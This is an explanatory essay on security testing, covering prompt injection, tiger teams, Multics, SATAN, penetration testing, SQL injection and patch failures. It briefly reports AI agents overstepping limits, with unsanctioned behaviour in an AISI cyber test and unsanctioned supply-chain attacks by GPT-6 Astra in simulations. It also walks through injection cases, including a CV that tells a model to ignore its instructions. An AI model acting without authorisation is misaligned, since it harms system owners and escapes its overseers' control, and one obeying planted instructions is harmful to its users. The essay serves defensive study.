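# Attacking systems in order to defend them: security practice and its limits for prompt injection

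## What prompt injection is, and three ways to build a defence from an attack

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The attacker plants an instruction in the text the model processes, and the model follows it instead of the instruction its user or developer gave. The software industry has long dealt with weaknesses by having a "red team" break in with the owner's permission, then fixing what the team finds. Developers of language models have adopted this practice. Some also train models on the attacks that worked, and some researchers copy the attacker's wording into the defender's own prompts.

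### How outside text reaches the model

Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, published in September 2022. Riley Goodside had just published examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model, abandoned a translation because the sentence it had to translate contained an instruction. Willison pointed out that the cause was an ordinary way to build a translation service, in which a program pastes the customer's sentence after a fixed line of instruction. The programmer intends the line as an instruction and the sentence as text to translate, but the model receives both as one piece of text.

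An email assistant works the same way. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the unread messages. The program fetches the messages, joins them to the request and sends the lot to the model as a single prompt; the model's continuation of that prompt is the summary the user reads. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, use this case to set out the attack in symbols. Call the user's instruction I, the honest messages D and the attacker's text D′. The output is then

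O = M(I + D + D′)

where M is the model and the plus signs mean only that one text follows another. The attacker controls D′ and nothing else, and picks it so that O fits the attacker's instruction, I′, instead of I. In their example the attacker sends one email, and the assistant tells the user that there is no new mail. Developers can put markers at the joins, but the markers go to the model along with everything else, and people disagree about how much protection they can ever give.

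*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives perhaps the plainest example. A recruiter's system instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, and adds each candidate's CV to that instruction. One candidate hides text in their CV instructing the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. If the model follows it, the candidate has had an instruction executed on the recruiter's system without logging in, just by sending the CV the recruiter asked for.

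This is *indirect* prompt injection. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker can leave text where an application will pick it up, without ever using the application. Until early 2023, most people had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The paper lists several places to leave the text, including web pages that a search tool retrieves, emails that an assistant reads, and code that a programming tool imports. The researchers tried some of these attacks on a live product, Bing Chat, which could read whatever page was open from a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser. Instructions on the page that were hidden from human visitors still affected the chatbot's behaviour.

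Attackers have since begun using prompt injection outside the laboratory. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, October 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails written for both the human recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

The harm from a successful injection depends on what the program does with the model's output. A bad summary misleads someone, but in an *agent*, an injection can lead to an action. An agent is a program that lets the model call tools (to send a message, change a file, or make a payment), adds the results to the prompt, and runs the model again until the task is finished. Each pass brings in more outside text, which may contain planted instructions.

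### Direct injection and jailbreaks

In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the user. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it as the main user supplying instructions that the system appends to more trusted ones, such as the developer's. A user might do this to make a chatbot reveal the developer's confidential prompt. In *indirect* prompt injection, a third party plants the text, and NIST adds that this often harms the user.

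A *jailbreak* is different from a prompt injection, though people confuse the two often enough that Willison (2024) complained about it. In a jailbreak, the attacker is a user who wants the model to produce material that its developer has forbidden. The techniques overlap, and NIST notes that an indirect injection can borrow jailbreaking methods. The wording of an attack therefore won't always show which kind it is, so it is more useful to ask who is attacking whom.

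A model can defend against a jailbreak by refusing, because the request itself is the problem. In an indirect injection, the user's request is innocent, and the poisoned document may also contain facts the user needs. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says the agent has to ignore the injected instruction and still use the data around it. Refusing is not a safe fallback either, because NIST lists making a system unavailable among an attacker's possible goals. If an email assistant stops working whenever a message looks suspicious, any stranger can disable it by emailing its owner.

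### How researchers keep score

Researchers usually measure an attack by its *attack success rate*, the share of cases in which the attacker gets the intended result, but they differ on what counts as a case and what counts as success.

He and colleagues study agents and measure the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's task. In *Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) study question answering and check whether the model's response contains the answer to the injected instruction. They count a response that answers both the user and the attacker as a success for the attacker.

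Repeated attempts also make success rates hard to compare. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attack model of that name, which the company trained to break its own systems, and gives a success rate averaged over every attempt the model made in test environments it had not trained on. The same document compares GPT‑Red with human red-teamers using a different measure, the share of scenarios in which the attacker found something that worked. Against the older model GPT-5.1, this was 84% for GPT‑Red and 13% for the humans. The two measures can differ widely even when the model attacked is equally vulnerable. If an attack works one time in a hundred, and an attacker makes a hundred independent attempts at each task, the success rate per attempt is 1%, but the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeds is about 63%, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

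A low attack success rate means little by itself, because a model that does nothing is very hard to attack. So researchers also measure *utility*, how well the defended system still does its ordinary work. He and colleagues measure both the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking (benign utility) and the share of the user's tasks it completes during an attack (utility under attack). In one of their experiments, a standard form of training against attacks cut a small Llama model's benign utility from about 40% to about 15%. Chen and colleagues measure utility by checking for correct answers with the defence switched on and no attack in the documents. This is a fair test of whether the defence interferes with ordinary work, but it doesn't show whether the model still answers the user's question correctly when the documents contain an attack.

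Attacks also differ in how much effort the attacker makes. A *static* attack is written in advance and does not change, so a collection of them makes a test that is easy to run and repeat. An *adaptive* attack responds to the defence, but He and colleagues point out in a footnote that the word has two meanings, which they call "defense-adaptive" and "iterative-adaptive". Machine-learning researchers tend to use the first meaning, an attacker who knows the defence and designs around it. Security people tend to use the second, an attacker who keeps probing the target and revises the attack based on the results. An attacker can be either without being the other. For example, one job applicant might know how the recruiter's software guards its prompt but have only one attempt, while another might know nothing about the software but be able to submit a hundred versions.

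The choice of attacker can reverse the result of a test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences, including the "sandwich", which repeats the user's instruction after the untrusted text so that the model reads it last. Static attacks from a standard set of agent tasks succeeded against the sandwich as little as 1% of the time. An automated search that scored and rewrote its failed attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. A near-zero success rate for static attacks is therefore rather weak evidence for any defence. The sandwich contains no attack wording, so this result does not settle whether a defence with such wording would do better.

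A real attacker may not have such conditions. He and colleagues allow about 250 attempts on each task and let the attacker see what the agent did every time, whereas the job applicant probably sees only a single rejection letter. But attackers can rehearse elsewhere. OpenAI let GPT‑Red practise on a close simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. The resulting attack then worked on the real agent and achieved all three goals, including cancelling another customer's order.

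### Three uses of an attack

An attack that works can help the defender in at least three ways, and it matters a good deal which one is meant.

An attack can be a test that leads to a repair. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes automated red teaming as a way to find and patch weaknesses in the company's browser agent before criminals exploit them. The attack shows that a weakness exists, but the repair need not resemble the attack. A recruiter who learns about the hidden text might have the program remove anything a human reader couldn't see, or stop letting the model decide whom to interview, then run the same CV through again to check the repair.

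An attack can be used as training data. OpenAI had GPT‑Red generate injections and trained its model GPT-5.6 on them, rewarding resistance. Attacks that succeed as tests don't necessarily make good training data. He and colleagues collected attacks from two automated red teams and trained two small models on them, using two methods for each model. One red team had broken more of the practice tasks than the other, yet in three of the four comparisons its attacks produced the more vulnerable model. They think this is probably because it kept rewording the same few tricks.

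The defender can also reuse the attack's wording. Chen and colleagues take the phrases attackers use to turn a model away from its task and place them after the untrusted text, followed by the user's original instruction instead of an injected one. They call these phrases a "shield prompt". The method is meant to work because attacker and defender both want the model to drop one instruction and follow another. The phrases are in every request the product sends to the model, whether or not anyone is attacking.

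The reputation of security testing does not justify this last practice, the use of shield prompts. A red team's success shows that a particular input got past a particular system, which is reason enough to repair that system. A shield prompt depends on the much stronger claim that wording borrowed from an attack will prevail over whatever the next attacker writes, even if that attacker has read it. This does not show that shield prompts fail, but whether they work has to be judged by measurements like those of Chen and colleagues.

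There are three positions on these practices. Chen and colleagues hold that text that reliably diverts a model from its instructions can also return it to them, and that stronger attacks tend to make stronger defences. OpenAI and He and colleagues rely on training, provided a red team finds enough attacks of enough different kinds. David C holds that current models have no firm boundary between instructions and data, so work on prompts and training can reduce the risk but probably never remove it, and designers should limit what a misled model can do. Much of the disagreement is about two questions of fact: whether a defence made from known attacks still holds when the attacker knows about it and can keep trying, and whether engineers can put the fix where the attacker's text cannot reach it and still have a useful system.

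## The case for breaking into your own systems

Engineers were breaking into computers with the owner's permission long before language models existed. In the early 1970s the US military called the people who did this "tiger teams". Defenders of the practice argue that designers check a system against what they expect users to do, but intruders do other things. The owner should therefore have someone try those things first and fix whatever worked.

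### Tiger teams and Multics

In 1972, the US Air Force wanted computers that many people could use at once, some cleared to read secret files and some not. Nobody trusted existing machines to keep the secret files from users without clearance, so the Air Force ran separate computers for separate levels of secrecy or cleared every user to the highest level on the machine. This may have cost it an extra $100 million a year.

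Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the conclusions of a panel that the Air Force had asked for solutions to its computer security problems. The panel worried most about the "malicious user", who has a legitimate account and writes a program that takes control of the operating system. Guards and locked doors don't stop someone who is allowed to log in. Anderson explained that commercial designers had never planned for such a person because they assumed any breach of the rules was an accident.

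Tiger teams had already shown this in practice, on standard commercial systems and on others that had supposedly been secured. The panel knew of no tiger team that had failed. Anderson still thought their value questionable, because the results depend so much on who is on the team, and because an owner who fixes every flaw the team found cannot tell whether others remain. If the team fails to get in, the system may be secure, or the team may not have been good enough. The unbroken record may also be misleading, since a team that failed had little reason to publicize it.

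One break-in from this period is unusually well documented. In *Multics Security Evaluation*, Karger and Schell (1974) describe how they attacked Multics, a time-sharing system that MIT used and Honeywell sold. It was a hard target for its time because its designers had made security a goal from the start. The Air Force wanted to pay for further improvements, but Honeywell said Multics was already secure enough. Karger and Schell (2002) recall in *Thirty Years Later* that they carried out the evaluation to provide evidence against that claim.

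Karger and Schell were Air Force officers who used computer time that the Air Force bought from MIT, which routinely sold it. They had no privileged account on MIT's machine. They rehearsed on a duplicate at an Air Force research centre, then attacked MIT's machine and found ways past its hardware, its software and its operators' procedures. They read the password file and altered the records that should have shown their activity. In their view, Multics was better designed than its rivals but still unfit to hold secrets on a machine open to people without clearance.

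Karger and Schell also tested how Honeywell delivered Multics, which no diagram of the system would have included. They planted a trap door, a hidden way past the protections, on a newer model of the machine at MIT, where developers prepared future versions. Honeywell then shipped the trap door to the Pentagon. They had made it harmless and hinted at it in their published report, yet nobody found it until about a year after publication, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors.

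The Air Force got its improvements, and Honeywell included them in the standard product. In 1985 the US National Computer Security Center gave Multics a B2 rating. Most other systems with added security aimed for a lower grade. This is about the best result a tiger team could hope for, though it took more than ten years and involved adding new access controls as well as fixing the holes.

Few owners could wait for better designs. *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, by Hebbard, Fishman and colleagues, describes a successful attack on a large time-sharing system and defends penetration testing as a cost-effective measure in the meantime. A break-in also gives the owner an idea of how skilled an attacker has to be. Schell (2015), in an article first published in 1979, drew on experience of undetected break-ins to argue that a hostile power would need nobody more skilled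 than a normally competent computer professional.

### Farmer and Venema, and the SATAN scanner

By 1993 the typical owner of a vulnerable system was an overworked administrator with a few dozen Unix machines on the internet. In *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into it*, Farmer and Venema proposed that these administrators attack their own machines. An administrator would borrow an account at a friendly site, examine the home network from there, write down everything a stranger could learn about it, and work out what the stranger could do with that information.

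Much of the danger came from services that were working as intended. One service might list a machine's accounts to anyone who asked, and another might share folders across the network. By combining the two, an outsider could find an account whose folder was open to everybody and log in as its owner. A reviewer who checked each service separately might well have approved both.

Farmer and Venema found a similar problem with trust between machines. Users could list other machines they wanted to log in from without a password. Farmer and Venema informally surveyed about a dozen sites, with more than 200 machines and 40,000 accounts, and found that close to a tenth of the accounts had such a list. Every site directly on the internet trusted a user or machine somewhere else, so its security depended partly on an administrator it didn't employ. Nearly all the administrators surveyed knew a great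 deal about security, and Farmer and Venema could only guess what an ordinary site looked like.

Farmer and Venema published the intruders' methods because intruders already had them. Attackers shared what they knew, while administrators had little spare time and no easy way to find out, so secrecy mostly kept the information from the people who needed it to defend their systems. They also thought that an administrator who understood why a setting was dangerous would make better decisions than one who had only been given a list of things to switch off. They accepted that some readers would use the paper to break into other people's machines.

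Farmer and Venema used a case of their own to show how badly administrators needed help. An intruder had used one of their systems to attack another site, and they found that the intruder was working through a list of 656 commercial machines. A stranger could get the password files from 24 of them. Farmer and Venema ran a publicly available guessing program on the files, using a cheap workstation, and had more than 50 passwords in ten minutes. After a few days they had 259 of the 1,594 passwords, including five that gave full control of a machine.

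Typing the checks by hand was tedious, so they wrote a program to run them, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, or SATAN. In *satan*, a notice posted with the program, Venema (1995) explained that SATAN looked for about a dozen well-known problems and reported them without exploiting them. For each problem, it gave the administrator an explanation and a remedy. Venema wrote that SATAN would inevitably find something on any network of more than a few dozen machines.

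Many people expected SATAN's public release in April 1995 to be a disaster. On the day of the release, The Independent quoted an industry newspaper that compared it to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes". CERT, which issued security warnings to internet sites, thought that attackers would probably use the program to find victims, and had to publish a separate warning about a hole in SATAN itself. Time's *The Devil in the Network* reported that Farmer's employer, Silicon Graphics, had told him not to publish the program if he wanted to keep his job. He published it anyway and lost his job. People downloaded tens of thousands of copies in two days, but by the end of the week there had been no wave of attacks, and some security experts had begun to praise the program.

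A few quiet days are not much evidence about what attackers did with SATAN later. The release was also more cautious than the assault-rifle comparison suggests. Under the plan reproduced in *Satan-where to find it*, selected experts would get the program in February and major sites would get it in March, when the public would get only the documentation. Farmer and Venema also had more intrusive tools, which they did not share.

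### What happens in a penetration test

SATAN only reported possible weaknesses, whereas penetration testers also exploit them, within limits the owner has set. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), published as NIST Special Publication 800-115, divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting, with repairs to follow. The recruiter example from the previous section can illustrate what an owner gets from each stage if we leave out the language model and suppose that the company wants to know whether an outsider could reach its applicants' files.

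The planning stage involves no testing. Managers approve the test in writing, set its goals, and agree rules with the testers, who may have to avoid certain techniques or work only at certain hours. Scarfone and colleagues tell testers to check that every public network address on their list belongs to the client. The recruiter might then discover that another firm runs part of its website and hasn't been asked for permission.

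During discovery, testers acting as outsiders start with little more than those addresses. They search public sources for names and technical details, scan for machines that respond, and check the software on them against databases of known weaknesses. Suppose the recruiter's network diagram shows two servers and the testers find a third, which somebody set up for a graduate scheme and forgot. A design review based on the diagram would have missed it.

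Discovery turns up suspected weaknesses, but automated scanners raise many false alarms, so the testers try to get in to find out which weaknesses are real. Much of what they exploit is mundane, such as insecure default settings, wrong file permissions, and programs that don't check what a user has typed. SQL injection, which people often compare to prompt injection, exploits this last kind of fault. A successful attack often gives only limited access, so the testers look around from their new position and try again. In the recruiter's case, the forgotten server might contain nothing of value except an administrator's password that also opens the applicant database. A reviewer might consider either fault minor, but together they expose every applicant's data.

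The attempt also tests the recruiter's staff. A reviewer can confirm that the company has an alarm system, but only an attempted break-in shows whether the person on duty notices the alarm and responds.

Testers keep written logs during the test as evidence that the attack worked. They can agree to stop before a step that would cause damage, but a test on live systems may still crash them or expose private information. Scarfone and colleagues therefore advise owners to consider testing a copy filled with invented personal data. Copies usually differ from the live system in some way, so the test can miss weaknesses. If the owner can accept the risk, a live test produces evidence that is much harder to dispute. For example, Honeywell could hardly dismiss a copy of the Multics password file as it had a general worry about the system.

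The final report describes the weaknesses, rates the risk and advises the owner how to reduce it. Scarfone and colleagues also want organisations to look for the root cause, which may have little to do with technology. For the recruiter, the cause might be that nobody has the job of switching off old servers.

The recruiter then has to make repairs. It can change the password today, but if it switches off the server, it may discover that the payroll department has come to depend on it. A reviewer working from the diagram would not have known that either. Critics of "penetrate and patch" have long argued that such repairs don't make a system secure.

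Finally, the testers repeat the attack, because the recruiter may believe it has changed the password everywhere and still have missed a machine. Scarfone and colleagues say that an owner who already knows about a weakness can test early to confirm it exists, or wait and test after fixing it to confirm it is gone.

All this takes skilled people a lot of time. Scarfone and colleagues suggest that once a year may be enough, with cheaper scans in between, and they describe any assessment as a snapshot of security. If the recruiter sets up another temporary server the following week, the report will not cover it.

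### How much the evidence supports

After the argument over SATAN, Farmer surveyed about 2,200 systems in November and December 1996 (Farmer 1996, *Shall We Dust Moscow?*). Most belonged to prominent or commercial websites, including those of banks, newspapers and federal institutions. For comparison, he scanned roughly 500 machines picked more or less at random (*Testing methodology*). Using simple checks, and without breaking into any of the systems, he found serious potential weaknesses in nearly two-thirds of the prominent sites, about twice the rate among the random machines. Garfinkel (1996), in *SATAN uncovers high risk of Web attack*, reported that nearly one-third of the prominent sites were highly vulnerable.

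It is surprising that banks did worse than machines picked at random, since one would expect a bank to take more care. Perhaps a busy commercial site runs more software and so has more to get wrong. Farmer warned that this was not a proper statistical survey. Because he did not try to get in, his figures count suspected weaknesses, and a penetration test would have shown some of them to be false alarms.

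Farmer's survey, the tiger teams and the stolen password files are strong evidence that outsiders who look for holes will find them, even at places with expert staff or a lot to lose. They are much weaker evidence that testing makes systems safer. Showing that would require comparing the number of break-ins at tested and untested organisations over time, which neither Farmer nor the tiger teams did. Multics did improve after its test, but it is a single case, and its owner had the money and patience to redesign parts of it.

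### AI and the price of a test

Scarfone and colleagues suggested testing once a year partly because skilled people are expensive. AI models can now do some of this work, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks to measure how well they do it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into its hardest network without human help in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, but the model's safeguards were off, no defenders were watching, and a setup error gave it a head start.

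The change has been quick. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network that AISI had built. AISI reported that a later version succeeded there in 6 of 10 attempts, and on a second network in 3 of 10. In those tests, the model started with a foothold inside the network, and AISI had planned the route through it. The December network had stronger security and no planted route.

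Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which models looked for unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware rather than in a simulated company. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the "elite" class. Oddly, GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which may mean that difficulty for a person is a poor guide to difficulty for a model.

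The British government has begun trying out models in its own cyber defence, partly because simulations reveal only a limited amount about real networks (DSIT and NCSC, *When AI Leaves the Lab*, 2026). After the December result, the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

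At $50 an attempt, owners could test their systems after every significant change instead of once a year, so the results would be out of date less often. But the $50 covers only computing. People still have to agree the scope, check the findings and make the repairs, and a company that receives a new report every night may soon have more confirmed vulnerabilities than its staff can fix. Criminals who obtain a similar model will pay about the same and won't need to agree a scope with anyone.

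Permission is also harder to enforce when the tester is an AI. A human tester who attacks systems outside the agreed targets risks being sued and losing their career. AISI has published an incident report about unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during a routine cyber test. AISI also found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. An owner who uses a model as a tester therefore needs technical barriers around the test as well as written rules.

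### What has to be true for it to work

Permission protects testers legally, and it also has practical value for the owner. The contracts for the Multics evaluation stated that the Air Force was buying computer time for security testing, and Karger and Schell worked under a rule that they must do no real harm. They kept their attack programs encrypted when not in use, locked the decrypted passwords in a safe approved for top-secret papers, and delayed publication until the holes they described were closed. Because their testing was authorized, they could also answer questions from people at MIT, who contacted them for years afterwards about unexplained crashes in case they were responsible.

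Test results are also more useful if the system won't change much soon afterward. Scarfone and colleagues advise that if a major upgrade is coming, it may be better to wait and test the upgraded system. The same concern applies when a company red-teams a language model and then replaces it, because the findings describe a model no longer in use.

Other people must be able to reproduce a finding. Otherwise the system's owner cannot confirm the problem, and if the attack fails after a repair, nobody knows whether the repair worked or the attack was always unreliable. *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes* (Saltzer, 1974) shows how MIT handled this. The memo, which went to the system's developers and to Schell, listed only problems that someone had reported and verified and that MIT had not yet fixed on its own machine.

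Finally, someone with the power to change the system has to act on the finding. The administrators Farmer and Venema wrote for often lacked that power. One widely used service for sharing account information had almost no way to check who was asking for it, and no setting could properly fix that, so Farmer and Venema advised avoiding the service or using it as little as possible. Another hole, in a mail program, affected nearly every vendor's version because they all descended from the same code, and most administrators had to wait for a new release. A company that builds an email assistant on another firm's language model is in a similar position. It can rewrite its own prompts, filter the messages and stop the assistant from sending replies, but if the fault is in how the model treats instructions, the company has to wait for the firm that trained the model to fix it.

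## When a repair prompted by an attack lasts

*Exploit-driven patching* means repairing a system in response to a working attack, then checking that the attack now fails. The quickest repair stops the exact attack in the tester's report, but it may leave the underlying fault in place, and then a slightly different attack will work. How long a repair lasts depends largely on how far the developer looks beyond the reported attack to the fault that allowed it.

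### From the attack to its cause

Suppose the recruiter's website has a page where applicants type their surname to see how their application is going. The program behind the page puts the surname into a command written in SQL, the language most databases use:

`SELECT status FROM applications WHERE surname = 'Brown'`

The programmer wrote everything here except "Brown", and the two apostrophes tell the database where the surname starts and stops. This works until someone called O'Brien applies:

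`SELECT status FROM applications WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'`

The database takes the apostrophe in O'Brien as the end of the surname, tries to read the rest as part of the command, and returns an error. The error is a nuisance for O'Brien, but an attacker can take it as a sign that visitors can write part of the command. If the attacker types an apostrophe and then a condition that is true of every applicant, the page will list them all. This attack is called SQL injection, and David C notes that it can also let an attacker change the database or run programs on the machine that hosts it.

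When a penetration tester reports the problem, the developer first reproduces the attack on a copy of the site, using the input from the tester's log. The developer later uses the same input to check the repair.

Next, the developer looks for the cause. The fault is that the program pastes a stranger's text into a command, not that the text contains an apostrophe. Stone (2022), a researcher at Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, recommends this "root cause analysis". Her reason is that a developer who skips it may block only the demonstration attack and leave the vulnerability in place.

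The developer then changes the code and keeps the attack as a *regression test*, a check that runs automatically whenever anyone alters the program. Another article by Stone (2022) describes a flaw in Apple's browser, Safari, that developers fixed in 2013 and accidentally brought back in 2016. It came to light in 2022 that attackers were exploiting it. A test based on the original attack would have had a good chance of catching the mistake in 2016.

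Finally, the developer looks for *variants*, other places with the same or a similar mistake. The recruiter's programmers probably built the login page and the vacancy search the same way as the status page. According to Stone, most researchers who find one vulnerability find others at the same time, so an attacker may have another ready when the developer fixes the first.

### Filters, escaping and parameterised queries

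The developer could try to fix the status page by rejecting any surname that contains the text in the tester's report. The regression test would pass, but an attacker could use any of countless other conditions that are true of every applicant. If the developer rejected all apostrophes instead, an applicant named O'Brien couldn't check the status of their application. David C warns against the same kind of filter for prompt injection, where an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

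A better repair is *escaping*. The program marks each apostrophe in the visitor's text so that the database treats it as an ordinary character. O'Brien can then use the page, and the reported attack fails along with many others like it. But the programmer has to remember to do this everywhere, and the right way to do it depends on where the text goes. For example, SQL doesn't need apostrophes around numbers. If another page takes an application number and puts it straight into a command, escaping apostrophes won't stop an attacker from adding a condition that contains none.

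With a *parameterised query*, the program sends the database a command with a gap in it:

`SELECT status FROM applications WHERE surname = ?`

It sends the surname separately. The database works out what the command means before it fills the gap, so it can only compare the visitor's text with the surnames it holds. If the attacker enters the text from the report, the database looks for an applicant with that surname and finds nobody. David C says the database can never interpret the input as an instruction.

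Parameterized queries protect only the database commands that use them, so the developer still has to look for other commands with the same fault. A parameter can also hold only a value, not a column name. If visitors can choose which column to sort by, the program should pick the column from a fixed list, because pasting the visitor's choice into the command would allow SQL injection again.

The developer learned from the attack where the program failed to separate commands from data, and wrote a parameterised query that separates them. The developer would have written the same query if the tester had used a completely different input. The attacker's wording appears only in the regression test, which visitors don't use. In David C's view, prompts can't be repaired this way because a language model does not process instructions and data differently.

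Even this good repair took a long time to spread. David C writes that SQL injection was first described in the 1990s and that attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had dealt with the problem. It took a decade of break-ins and leaks to bring better defaults and approaches, and SQL injection is now rare in websites. The defaults probably mattered a great deal, since a programmer in a hurry tends to use whatever the toolkit offers first.

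### The objection to "penetrate and patch"

Many faults have no fix as simple as a parameterised query, and developers often patch whatever the last tester found and wait for the next report. Critics call this "penetrate and patch". Their basic objection is that although a successful attack proves a hole exists, no number of failed attacks proves that none remain.

Anderson had raised this worry in 1972, and Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, developed it into a general case against what he called the "penetrate and patch treadmill". The sun would burn out before anyone could try every program that might break into a large computer, so any practical test covers only a tiny part of the possibilities. Schell thought the Air Force was lucky that its computers were so easy to break into. He expected more danger later, when a team would fail to break in and somebody would take the failure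 as proof of security.

Schell also had practical reasons from his time on tiger teams. One team broke into GCOS, a General Electric system at the Pentagon. An organisation that handled intelligence data then spent a lot of effort fixing basically the same system, and the team easily got around the fixes. When the military chose GCOS again for a command and control system, the testers found so many deep flaws that they judged it impossible to secure. Multics had a far better design, but after Honeywell corrected every programming flaw in the team's report, the team broke into the new version through a flaw that the corrections had introduced.

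Schell thought that holes tend to come from oversights in hard design problems rather than from stupidity, and that whoever writes the fix faces the same problem. The designer also has to find every hole, because an attacker needs only one, and Schell had noticed that new testers found new holes after earlier teams had found all they could.

He wanted a *security kernel* instead. This is a small set of programs, perhaps ten or twenty, which together with some hardware controls all access to information. Its designers write down the access rules as a mathematical model and prove that the rules prevent leaks whatever the other programs do. The evaluator then has to check only that the kernel follows the model, and can ignore the countless possible attacks. Like a parameterised query, but on a much larger scale, the kernel puts a boundary in one place and makes everything go through it. It was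 expensive. The Air Force had just ended its programme with about $8 million of work done and another $10 million to go, so Schell was partly arguing to get the funding restored.

McGraw (2006), in *Beyond the Badness-ometer*, made a similar complaint about the commercial tools of the time, which ran a fixed set of attacks against a program. He called such a tool a "badness-ometer" because its scale ran from "Deep Trouble" to "Who Knows". It could show that a program was in a terrible state, but not that it was secure. McGraw thought penetration testing worked well for networks, where an administrator can usually restore a known correct setting. A problem deep in a company's own software may have no obvious fix. He still hoped everyone would buy a badness-ometer, because people who know they are in trouble might do something about it.

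McGraw's employer sold software-quality services, so he too had an alternative to promote, but the logical point still holds. A test that finds no holes doesn't prove that a system is secure. That point doesn't settle whether repairs made after an attack do much good, which depends on how often the repairs fail and whether the number of holes ever falls.

### How often patches fail

Project Zero tracks *zero-days*, vulnerabilities that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about them or has a fix. By 15 June 2022, researchers had detected and disclosed 18 that year. Stone found that at least nine were variants of already patched vulnerabilities, and four of these were variants of zero-days from 2021.

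The patches had failed in several ways. In Windows and in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, developers had blocked the route that the demonstration attack took through the program but had not fixed the cause, and attackers found another route. On the iPhone, a program had accepted data of the wrong size, and the patch rejected data that was too large but not data that was too small. In Safari and in another part of Windows, later changes had undone a repair.

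The share varies from year to year. It was 25% in 2020, according to Stone's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021). For all of 2022 it was 17 out of 41, according to Security Affairs' *In 2022, more than 40% of zero-day exploits used in the wild*, so the half-year figure was somewhat higher than the full-year one.

These numbers show that incomplete repairs account for a large share of the flaws attackers use, but not that nearly half of all patches fail. They cover only vulnerabilities that attackers exploited and somebody noticed, so patches that work aren't counted. Attackers also presumably look for bad patches, because a half-repaired flaw takes less work to exploit than a new one.

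Stone takes this as a reason to patch better. When researchers catch a zero-day in use, the attacker has failed, and defenders can learn how the attack worked. An attacker can reuse most of the old work if the repair is incomplete, but a complete repair forces them to find a new vulnerability, study an unfamiliar part of the program and develop a new exploit. Stone suggests that software makers show a proposed patch to the person who reported the flaw, who is well placed to judge whether it fixes the cause. Stone also suggests that they try to block the techniques attackers use after getting in, so that the next vulnerability is less useful.

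This partly answers Schell. Stone estimates that better patching and regression tests could have prevented at least half of the zero-days in the first part of 2022, without a redesign of Windows. But better patching and testing take staff and planning, and Stone concedes that a thorough repair can conflict with a quick one while users are under attack.

A sound patch may also fail to reach the people who need it. In November 2022, Beer (2022), also of Project Zero, wrote that the maker of the Mali graphics chip had fixed several vulnerabilities, but the fixes had not yet reached phones from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and Google itself. Until they did, the phones' owners could do little to protect themselves from anyone who had learned about the flaws from the announcement.

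### Whether the flaws run out

Even perfect patches for a few hundred flaws would achieve little if a program had vastly more. In his 2004 paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla tried to measure whether this was the case. He mainly asked whether someone who finds a flaw should tell the software's maker, who then publishes a patch. Publishing the patch also alerts attackers to the flaw, and many owners leave their machines unpatched for months. If the finder says nothing, the flaw does no harm unless an attacker also discovers it.

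Let p be the chance that an attacker finds the flaw independently. Let C_pub be the cost of the break-ins that follow a public announcement, and C_priv the extra cost of the period when only attackers know. Disclosure reduces the expected cost of break-ins only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If attacks during the secret period do half as much damage as attacks during the public one, for example, p has to be more than two-thirds. Rescorla thought p was probably much lower.

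He estimated p from the rate at which people found flaws. Suppose a program is released with N flaws and people find each at a constant average rate b. The expected number found per month after t months is then

N × b × e^(−bt)

The rate at which people find flaws in a system falls over time as the flaws run out. If the rate doesn't fall, so many flaws must remain that two people are very unlikely to find the same one. Rescorla tested for a decline in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, which had between 39 and 111 recorded flaws each. He found no statistically significant downward trend in any of them, whether he fitted a straight line or an exponential curve. He then grouped flaws from a wider set of programs by the year in which they first appeared, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

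When he pooled all the flaws, which he knew would exaggerate the decline, the curve had a time constant of 48.6 months, so half the remaining flaws would be found about every 34 months (48.6 × ln 2). This was the strongest case he could make for the idea that flaws run out.

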